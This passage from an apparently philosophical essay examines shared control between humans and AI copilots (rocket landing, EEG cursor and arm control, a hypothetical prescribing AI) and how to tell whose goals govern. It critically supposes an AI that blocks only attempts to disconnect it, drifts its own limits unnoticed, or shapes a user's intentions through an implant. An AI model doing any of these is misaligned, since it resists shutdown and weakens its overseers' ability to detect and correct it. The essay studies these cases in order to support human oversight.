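The always-on copilot was best at preventing crashes, but it often kept players from landing at all or landed them in the wrong place. Its weakness was clearer in another test, which used a simulated arm and an expert computer program in place of the human. The program hit 18.8 targets a minute both alone and with the interventional copilot. With the always-on copilot it hit none, possibly because the copilot could not tell exactly where the program was aiming.

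Players felt that their inputs affected the rocket's path about as much with the interventional copilot as when they flew alone. But the copilot raised their success rate from 14 to 92 per cent, so it must have made the difference in most of the successful landings. It intervened most often at the start, when a random force knocked the rocket off balance, and at touchdown. In between, players may have flown for long stretches as Jones votes, with a backup that did nothing, but this was seldom true of a whole landing.

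### Moving a cursor and a robotic arm by EEG

A year later, the same laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), led by Jonathan Kao, reported on copilots for people who control a device with their brain activity. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), by Johannes Lee, Kao and colleagues, participants wore a cap that recorded electrical activity through the scalp (EEG), and software decoded it into movements. EEG is safer than an implant but much noisier, so a copilot can help more.

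Three of the four participants had no motor impairments, and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down by a spinal cord injury. The researchers had also tested two other people with spinal cord injuries for a day each, but could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue.

In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets arranged in a circle and held it on each for half a second. The team trained the cursor copilot by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward. In Hart (2025), *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, team member Sangjoon Lee says the system infers what the user wants by combining the decoder's current output with the user's control history, the way the task works and information about the surroundings, such as video of the robotic arm.

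In the other task, participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks onto four crosses on a table. A camera and image-recognition software located the blocks and crosses. The participant steered the arm, and when it came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of an available block or cross, the copilot automatically picked up or put down the block.

The participant with paralysis controlled the cursor 3.9 times better with the copilot, and the others 2.1 times better, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. (An abstract that the group released with its data before publication gave his figure as 4.3.) UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it.

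He still failed often. In a simpler version with one block and one cross, he succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The other three together succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 of 80 with it.

Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) quotes an outside expert, Eduardo Fernández, who calls the study a preliminary proof of concept, with only one patient and tasks that did not simulate daily life. He also thinks the copilot helps "without taking control away from the user". That seems right about which block to move, since the participant chose where to steer the arm, but less accurate about the last few centimetres, where the machine did everything.

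The arm copilot acts when the user comes close to something she might want, whereas Black's computer would act if Jones leaned away from what Black wanted. The copilot therefore takes part in every successful move, so it is not a standby party in Frankfurt's sense. It can also act on a goal the user doesn't have if she steers too near one block on her way to another. In an early trial with a stricter rule that also depended on the direction of the user's command, the arm failed to pick up the right block and took a wrong one. Users could usually correct such mistakes by moving the block again.

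### Newer designs

Some researchers have since let the machine control all of the movement and left the human to supply only the goal. In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) used recordings from monkeys' brains to direct a simulated robotic arm. Their software reads a brief stretch of brain activity once to work out which direction the monkey was aiming for, then uses a camera to steer the arm until it has grasped one of three cubes. The best version completed 81 per cent of its grasps. When the researchers swapped in activity from a trial with a different goal, the arm's behaviour changed accordingly.

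The goal came from the brain activity and everything else from the machine. The software read the goal once and kept it fixed for the whole attempt, which could last about 23 seconds. If a person using such a system changed her mind after the arm started moving, she could not redirect it through the system. In some tests the researchers used only brain activity recorded before the monkey got the signal to move. That activity is a little like the sign Black looks for in Jones's brain, except that the machine uses it to carry out the choice rather than prevent it.

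Other designs share control over plans or proposals. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) describes a system for cars that combines the driver's plan with its own when she intervenes, and asks for her input when it has little confidence in its plan. In *From Proposal to Execution* (2026), an AI can propose an action, which the human can evaluate before it takes effect. This protects the human's decision better than any override rule, although the machine still influences which actions she considers. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) instead trains a copilot to correct the user's command, which doesn't require a machine that could do the task alone.

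An AI that performs badly alone can still be useful when it shares control with a person. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026), clinicians worked with a robot that steers instruments through blood vessels, in laboratory tests without patients. The AI alone succeeded in only 23 per cent of attempts. When the same AI shared control with a clinician, several methods of sharing succeeded in 92 to 97 per cent of attempts, at least about as well as a clinician controlling the robot directly. The clinicians' judgement evidently contributed a great deal to the higher success rate.

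### How copilots differ from Black

Frankfurt stipulates that Black is an excellent judge of what Jones will do, but real copilots make mistakes. With the interventional copilot, 8.2 per cent of flights still ended in a crash or outside the area, possibly because its estimates are based on an expert flying the rocket after the current command. It may therefore allow a command from which an expert could recover but a beginner could not. Since players could still crash, a defender of PAP can agree that they were responsible for landing safely, so copilots like this give us no new evidence against PAP.

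A copilot can also override a good command, because its estimates are wrong or the user's goal isn't on its list. If a player wanted to hover, he would count as flying badly for all nine landing places on the list. When the copilot overrides him, its intervention is part of the actual sequence, and he does not guide that movement of the rocket.

Jones doesn't know about Black, whereas most people who use a copilot know that they have one. Petra can learn to push backwards to cancel the machine's command. A player who trusts the copilot might stop levelling the rocket before touchdown. In both cases the copilot has changed what the user *commands*, as Hanna's AI could do without overriding her, so it becomes relevant to what the user does. The Lunar Lander results are weak evidence about this, since the players did not know which system they had. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular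 Neurointerventions* suggests that an AI could communicate its intended action or its confidence, so that clinicians can judge when to rely on it.

The most important difference is that Black would change Jones's decision, while these copilots change only movements. If the copilot fires a different thruster, the player still intends the same thing, though he may see the rocket do something else. He is like Sally with her driving instructor. A speech implant that fills in a word changes what the listener hears, but not what the user meant. So these devices leave the human's reasoning to run, even when they blend every command. They differ in how much of the resulting movement that reasoning controls.

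The copilots don't make anyone decide anything, so they also avoid Alvarez's objection that nobody can be made to decide. For the same reason, they cannot show what would happen to responsibility if a machine could replace someone's decisions, as Hanna's AI would.

But people sometimes start moving before they have decided. Petra might start reaching and choose a cup on the way. If the copilot guesses early and steers the arm towards the blue one, she may simply accept it. The copilot would then have made one option easier before she had chosen, though without intervening in her brain.

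### Measuring whose command prevailed

A recording of what the device did cannot show whose command it followed. That would require a log of the user's command, the copilot's command and the executed command at every step, along with the situation and either the value of α or whether the copilot intervened.

For an interventional copilot, we can then calculate the share of steps at which the user's command went through:

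share = 1 − (number of interventions / number of steps)

A 30-second flight with 50 steps a second has 1,500 steps. If the copilot intervened at 60 of them, the player's command took effect 96 per cent of the time. But all 60 interventions could have come in the last 1.2 seconds and prevented a crash. The log should therefore also record when the interventions happened and how many flights had none.

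*AURA* (2026) studies a navigation system that a human can take over, and measures the percentage of time under human control separately from the frequency of takeovers. When takeovers lasted longer in its tests, there were fewer of them, but the human was in control for more of the time. Either figure alone would have been misleading, as it would be for a copilot that takes over from a human.

Blending almost always changes the user's command, so it makes more sense to measure by how much. Collier and colleagues use the angle between the user's command and the executed one, which was about 15 degrees in Petra's case. Participants in their study tended to feel less in control when the average angle was larger.

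How often the two parties disagreed also matters. If the copilot would have done almost the same as the user, we learn very little from her command going through. The log should record the copilot's command even when it has no effect, so that we can see whose command the device followed at the steps where the two clearly differed.

To find out whether an intervention changed the outcome, a researcher could replay the user's commands in a simulation without the copilot. This works well up to the first intervention. After that, the user was responding to a situation the copilot had helped to create, and she would probably have given different commands without the copilot. Regular sessions without the copilot would help with this problem, and would also show whether the copilot had changed her habits.

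In a brain-computer interface, the "user's command" in the log is only the decoder's estimate of what the user wanted, so a copilot that overrides it may be correcting the decoder rather than the user. Kao's group could partly avoid this problem because they had told participants which blocks to move and in what order. They counted how many actions one would have to add, remove or replace to make the participant's actions match the instructions. Their public dataset, *Data* (2025), might also let others compare commands, if it stores the decoder's output separately from the copilot's. At home there would be no instructions to compare with, so someone would have to ask the user what she had been trying to do.

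## Whose goals govern when the AI could redirect its partner but does not?

When a person and an AI act together, even a perfect log of whose commands took effect would not be enough to determine whose goals govern. If the AI never changed anything, the person may share its goals, or she may never have wanted anything it would have blocked.

Hanna, the doctor whose AI changes any decision to prescribe less than 5 or more than 20 milligrams, is a convenient example.

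### A single prescription

Hanna decides on 10 milligrams and the AI does not intervene. There is a good case that her goals governed this prescription, because she reached the dose by weighing the patient's pain against the side effects. The AI would also have allowed 8 or 15 milligrams, so its limits can't explain why the patient got 10.

Fischer would take this view, because he looks at the actual sequence. Beckers reaches the same verdict about Jones and says that the causal structure is the same whether we ask about an action or its consequence. So the argument covers both Hanna's decision to prescribe the dose and the dose the patient received.

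There is also a good case that the AI's goals governed. We often judge who is in charge by asking who would prevail in a disagreement. If a manager runs a shop day to day but the owner can reverse any of her decisions, the owner is in charge, even in a week when he reverses none. Similarly, the patient could get 10 milligrams only because the AI permitted that dose.

This argument would be stronger if the AI could set any dose and let Hanna's stand because it would have chosen 10 milligrams itself. But the AI has no preference between 10 and 15, so it is odd to say that its goals governed the choice between them. The case for Hanna's goals also has a weak point, because her reasoning explains why she chose 10 but not what would have happened if she had wanted to give 30.

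The two arguments are about different questions. We should look at Hanna's reasoning to learn why the patient got 10 milligrams and whether to thank her for it, and at the AI to learn whether a patient who needs 30 milligrams would get them.

Philip Pettit, whose theory of domination bears on Hanna's freedom, has also explained how something can matter without doing anything. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000), he imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts, so they don't explain why it rolls straight, but they do explain why it would have kept more or less to its path if a gust of wind had pushed it. Pettit calls the posts standby causes and says they explain the *resilience* of the pattern.

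Hanna's reasoning, like the ball's own motion, explains the 10-milligram dose. The AI, like the posts, explains why the dose would have stayed between 5 and 20 milligrams if she had changed her mind. Pettit's point is about what would happen under other conditions, so it applies even to a single prescription. Over many prescriptions, though, some of those conditions are likely to occur.

### A thousand prescriptions

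This hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of explanation fit together. Hanna makes 1,000 decisions about the drug. She decides on 8 milligrams for 300 patients, 10 for 500, 15 for 180 and 30 for 20. The AI allows the 980 decisions to give less than 30 milligrams, and changes each decision to give 30 into a decision to give 20.

Three statements about this run are all true:

- Hanna's own reasoning produced 98 per cent of the doses.
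- Every dose was within the AI's permitted range.
- The AI prevailed in all 20 conflicts.

Quoting any of them alone would be misleading. For example, all 1,000 doses were within the range, but 980 of them would have been there without the AI, so it only raised the proportion from 98 to 100 per cent.

We can learn more by changing what each party wants and seeing what happens to the doses. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses a similar idea to ask whether an AI controls its own actions, which depends partly on whether they vary systematically with its goals. Here we can ask whether the *doses* vary with Hanna's goals or with the AI's limits. If h is the dose Hanna decides on, and L and U are the lower and upper limits, then:

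dose = min(max(h, L), U)

When Hanna decides on 10 milligrams, the formula gives min(max(10, 5), 20) = 10. When she decides on 30, it gives min(max(30, 5), 20) = 20. The table compares the original run with four variations for the same 1,000 patients.

| What changes | Permitted range | Overrides | Doses that differ from the original run | Average dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5–20 mg | 20 | – | 10.5 mg |
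| Hanna worries more about side effects and lowers every dose by 2 mg | 5–20 mg | 20 | 980 | 8.5 mg |
| Hanna decides to treat pain aggressively and triples every dose | 5–20 mg | 1,000 | 980 | 20 mg |
| The upper limit rises to 40 mg | 5–40 mg | 0 | 20 | 10.7 mg |
| The upper limit falls to 9 mg | 5–9 mg | 700 | 700 | 8.7 mg |

When Hanna becomes slightly more cautious, nearly all the doses change accordingly. When she triples the doses she wants to give, every patient gets the 20-milligram limit. Quadrupling them would have the same result, so her values no longer make a difference. Raising the limit to 40 affects only the patients she wanted to give 30, but lowering it to 9 changes most of the doses, even though Hanna hasn't changed her mind.

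The doses follow Hanna as long as she stays within the limits, and follow the limits when she does not. The 98 per cent in the original run depends on how well her present values fit the present range, so it is not a fixed measure of her share of control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in a way that allows both parties to have it. Someone is in control if they can choose realistic goals that would not come about anyway and reliably achieve them. A goal can be a single outcome or a set of acceptable ones, and we always have to ask who is in control and at what level. By this definition, Hanna is in control of which ordinary dose each patient gets, but not of whether anyone gets 30 milligrams. Whoever set the limits is in control of keeping doses within them.

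Counting decisions also treats them all as equally important. The 20 patients whose doses the AI reduced may have been the ones in the most pain. In a more extreme case, an AI might allow every decision a person made except a decision to disconnect it. If she tried to disconnect it only once in her life, her own reasoning would still produce almost all of her choices, but that one override would preserve the AI's ability to override her.

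### When the AI never intervenes

Suppose that Hanna makes 1,000 prescribing decisions without a single override. This is good evidence that overrides are rare. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a simple rule for surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication in their operations. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. For Hanna's 1,000 decisions, that limit is about 0.3 per cent.

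The rule works because, if each decision had a 0.3 per cent chance of triggering an override, the chance of 1,000 decisions without one would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A higher override rate would make such a run even less likely, so the 2 per cent rate in the earlier example is practically ruled out. But a rate just under 0.3 per cent is still possible, and it would mean nearly 30 overrides in the next 10,000 prescriptions.

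This limit applies only if Hanna keeps seeing the same mix of patients and thinking about them in the same way, and the AI keeps the same limits. The calculation also assumes that what happens with one prescription does not affect the chance of an override on the next.

The bigger difficulty is that a low override rate can have more than one explanation. Suppose a colleague, Omar, has the same kind of AI and has also made 1,000 decisions without an override. Hanna now thinks nobody should ever have more than 20 milligrams. Omar would give 30 to patients with a rare condition, but he hasn't met one. If one patient in 5,000 has the condition, the chance that he would see none in 1,000 is about 82 per cent.

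Hanna and Omar have identical records, but Hanna shares the AI's upper limit, while Omar has a conflict with the AI that has never come up. If both moved to a clinic that treated only the rare condition, the AI would still have no reason to override Hanna, but it would override Omar every time.

A run without conflicts also doesn't show that the AI would prevail, because the override is never tested. In the earlier run, by contrast, the AI prevailed in all 20 conflicts.

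Under Chin and colleagues' definition, one does not control a goal that would be achieved without any action, just as humanity does not control the sunrise. If Hanna would never go above 20 milligrams anyway, the AI does not control whether her doses stay within that limit, though it may control whether Omar's do. Pettit could reply that the AI makes Hanna's doses more resilient too, because she might change her mind. The record also doesn't show whether that is a serious possibility.

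### An overseer that changed its mind

Political scientists have faced the same problem with governments. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran asked whether the US Congress controlled regulatory agencies. They pointed out that Congress's infrequent investigations and punishments, which many people took as evidence that agencies did as they pleased, are also what we would expect if Congress had effective control. Congress needs to use the "club behind the door" less often when an agency fears it more.

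They tested the two theories by looking at how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted when the preferences of the Senate subcommittee overseeing it changed. They measured how strongly senators supported consumer protection using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a political group. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a consumer-credit law when the subcommittee's ratings were higher.

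After the 1976 election, most members of the subcommittee were new. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC already had many proceedings under way and could not change course at once. Public hearings and sanctions followed. On Weingast and Moran's account, this happened because the overseers had changed the limits, not because the agency was out of control.

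This is a real version of changing the range in Hanna's example, and it shows why we can learn so little from a quiet period. The results are also hard to interpret. A shift in public opinion might have influenced both the senators and the FTC. The subcommittee could influence budgets and appointments as well as punish the agency. The chairman who took over the FTC in 1977 had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee in the Senate. A hospital could similarly avoid overrides by hiring doctors who already preferred low doses.

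Hanna's hospital could run a cleaner test by giving her and Omar the records of imaginary patients with the rare condition. Omar would then reveal the disagreement without putting anyone at risk, unless he guessed the test's purpose and adjusted his answers.

### Who can change the limits?

The limits the AI enforces may express someone else's goals. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. If a hospital committee chose the limit of 20 milligrams, the committee's goals prevail when the AI overrides Hanna. If Hanna chose it herself, because she makes mistakes when she is tired, the AI enforces her earlier judgement against her later one, much as Ulysses's crew did with his. If the AI worked out the limit itself, it may be an entity with its own goals. Chin and colleagues think an AI can be such an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently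 goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious.

Who can change the limits matters at least as much as who first chose them. If Hanna can raise the upper limit whenever she likes, the AI prevails only as long as she lets it. If she chose the limit years ago and can no longer change it, she is in a much weaker position, even though the goal was originally hers.

Limits can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Suppose the AI learns from experience and lowers its upper limit by a hundredth of a milligram after each prescription. Nobody would notice a single change, but after 1,000 prescriptions the limit would have fallen from 20 to 10 milligrams. Hanna's record in the first hundred prescriptions would then be a poor guide to the last hundred.

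*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on brain implants, warns that a learning controller could gradually depart from the behaviour its makers had tested without anyone noticing. It recommends that an implant that adjusts its own stimulation should stay within a pre-approved "safe envelope" of voltages, frequencies and pulse widths. Clinicians would review any departure from this envelope and could restore an earlier version of the software.

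That envelope restricts the device, but Hanna's permitted range restricts only her, and nothing yet restricts the AI. A similar envelope for the AI could set how far it may move her limits and who must approve a larger change. The AI could still drift to the strictest setting allowed, so someone would have to monitor its changes within the envelope.

### Anticipation and advice

The original run assumed that Hanna ignores the AI when she makes up her mind. Suppose instead that she notices the AI changing her 30-milligram decisions to 20 milligrams, and starts choosing 20 milligrams for those patients herself. Overrides fall from 20 to none, and her own decisions now produce 100 per cent of the doses instead of 98 per cent, even though every patient gets the same dose as before.

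Hanna has stopped trying to do what she thought best, even though the log makes it look as if she has gained control. Legislators do something similar when they rewrite a bill to avoid a veto, and the president then signs it. Fischer could still say that Hanna guides these decisions, since she responds to a reason, namely that deciding on 30 milligrams would be pointless. But the 20-milligram doses are not evidence that she agrees with the AI.

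Advice raises a harder problem because Hanna may not know that it has influenced her. If the AI displays a suggested dose before she decides, and this makes her less inclined to give 30 milligrams, it achieves by advice what it would otherwise have achieved by overriding her. That may be entirely proper, for instance if the AI has told her about a danger she had overlooked. It is more worrying if she accepts the suggested dose because she is in a hurry.

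In *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, Hindriks (2021) makes a comparable objection to Pettit. Pettit had applied his idea of standby causes to self-interest, suggesting that people mostly act from habit and shared norms, and that self-interest takes over only when their behaviour threatens to go too far against their interests. In one of his examples, a golf club member starts to think about her own interests when the fees go up. Hindriks replies that people often compare fees before they join a club, so self-interest may have been at work all along.

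He also doubts that behaviour has only one explanation, since norms and self-interest often work together. The same is true of Hanna's doses once the AI advises her. We can no longer divide them into 980 from her and 20 from the AI, because its suggestions may have influenced any of them. She could write down a dose for some randomly chosen patients before seeing the AI's suggestion. That would show how much a particular suggestion moves her, but not how years of suggestions have shaped her judgement. Chin and colleagues also warn that people's ability to make decisions may decline after long use of AI.

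An implant might influence her without giving advice. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) discusses devices that read brain activity and automatically adjust their stimulation in response. In one example, stimulation makes a person form the intention to wave, and the intention then moves her arm in the usual way.

If Hanna's AI could do this, it could make her intend to prescribe 20 milligrams before she had considered 30. Her decision would be within the range, so the log would contain no override and would list the dose as hers. The AI would have intervened by producing her decision, but comparing only her decisions with the doses would not reveal this. The 98 per cent figure is therefore meaningful only if we know that the AI leaves her reasoning alone until she has decided.

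*Superintelligence, Superintimate* treats the AI's ability to redirect its partner as a practical risk. Adaptive brain stimulation for depression already acts on circuits that affect mood, and according to the essay there is no practical obstacle to going from stabilising someone's mood to nudging her. A change of mood could make a clinician more cautious about every patient she saw, even if no one can yet implant a particular decision about a dose.

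### A tool, a part of the user or a second agent?

Deciding what the AI is may seem to settle whose goals govern. If it is a tool, it has no goals of its own. If it is part of Hanna, its goals are hers. If it is a second agent, it may disagree with her. Philosophers have proposed all three views of implanted devices.

In *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, Parks (2025) develops a version of the tool view in which AI should be like a prosthesis, valuable because it restores a person's agency and not because it can act by itself. For example, a night-vision system can alert a drowsy driver to a cyclist and let her take over smoothly. Hanna's AI would fit this description if it warned her that 30 milligrams was an unusual dose. When it overrides her, it may still be a tool, but one that serves whoever set the limits.

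The tool view becomes less convincing when a device learns. Tesink and colleagues report the argument that an adaptive device's behavior may not be predictable from anyone's intentions, so it can be useful to treat the device as an agent. They assume for the sake of argument that such a device can be a minimal moral agent, meaning roughly that it acts autonomously, interacts with its surroundings and adapts. They acknowledge that other philosophers require consciousness for moral agency.

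They test the remaining views on an imaginary patient, X, who agrees to an implant that regulates her mood. She knows it will adapt, and she expects effects like those of her earlier antidepressants. After several months, the implant starts to stimulate her brain's reward circuits instead. This averts a depressive episode but makes her euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself.

Tesink and colleagues think that if X and the device are two agents, the device may have violated her rights. She consented to an adaptive treatment, but not to everything the device might do. They compare the device to a surgeon who has permission to remove a cyst and decides during the operation to carry out a second procedure.

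If X and the device are one agent, there is nobody else to violate her rights. The euphoria would be like a memory that comes to mind uninvited. This view is attractive because a device may contribute to so many of a person's thoughts that we can't separate its contribution from hers. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (2016) also argues that these devices can strengthen patients' autonomy by restoring movement or communication, although it may become harder to hold anyone to account.

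Tesink and colleagues also consider a hybrid view, on which X and her device sometimes act as one and sometimes separately. It is hard to say when they would be acting together, because shared action usually requires each party to know something about what the other intends, and X probably has no idea what her device is about to do.

These distinctions matter for rights and accountability, but they do not settle whose goals govern. If we count Hanna's AI as part of her, the 20 overrides become conflicts within Hanna, but the patients still get 20 milligrams when she had concluded that they needed 30. Similarly, calling X's implant part of her does not make the euphoria something she wanted. People often have conflicts with parts of themselves. Ann's kleptomania was part of her, but it was still unsafe, because it would have made her steal even if she had decided not to.

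Hanna and the AI could be entirely separate agents without being opponents, because they might have the same aims. To find out whose goals would prevail, we still have to change her values and the AI's limits and see which changes affect the doses.

### Would merging with AI make it safe?

Some people hope that joining human minds to AI would make advanced AI safe, because an AI that was part of us would share our goals or at least leave us in charge. A standby AI can seem to fulfill this hope, since the human makes nearly every decision herself and feels free.

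Hanna's example supports a small part of that hope. If the AI leaves her reasoning alone, she can have guidance control over all the choices it lets through, and can be responsible for them. But this would be true whether or not the AI shared her goals. Even after it has let a thousand of her choices through, their goals may match completely, or may conflict seriously in a situation that has not yet arisen.

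Merging could help an AI that was already trying to do what Hanna wanted, because an AI connected to her brain might learn more about her wishes than one that saw only her prescriptions. It would not make the AI give way to her, because the AI can know that she wants to give 30 milligrams and still change the dose to 20.

None of this shows that merging would be dangerous. The 20-milligram limit may be wise, and a fixed limit that doctors can review might save lives. But in that case the safety comes from having a good limit that people can correct, and a hospital could build the same kind of limit into an AI that had no connection to anyone's brain.

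A close connection may even make correction harder, because the AI can affect the judgement people would use to decide whether something had gone wrong. Before relying on a merged system, people would need evidence from cases in which the human and the AI disagree, including disagreements about whether to disconnect the AI. They should ideally gather it while the human can still disconnect the AI without its permission.
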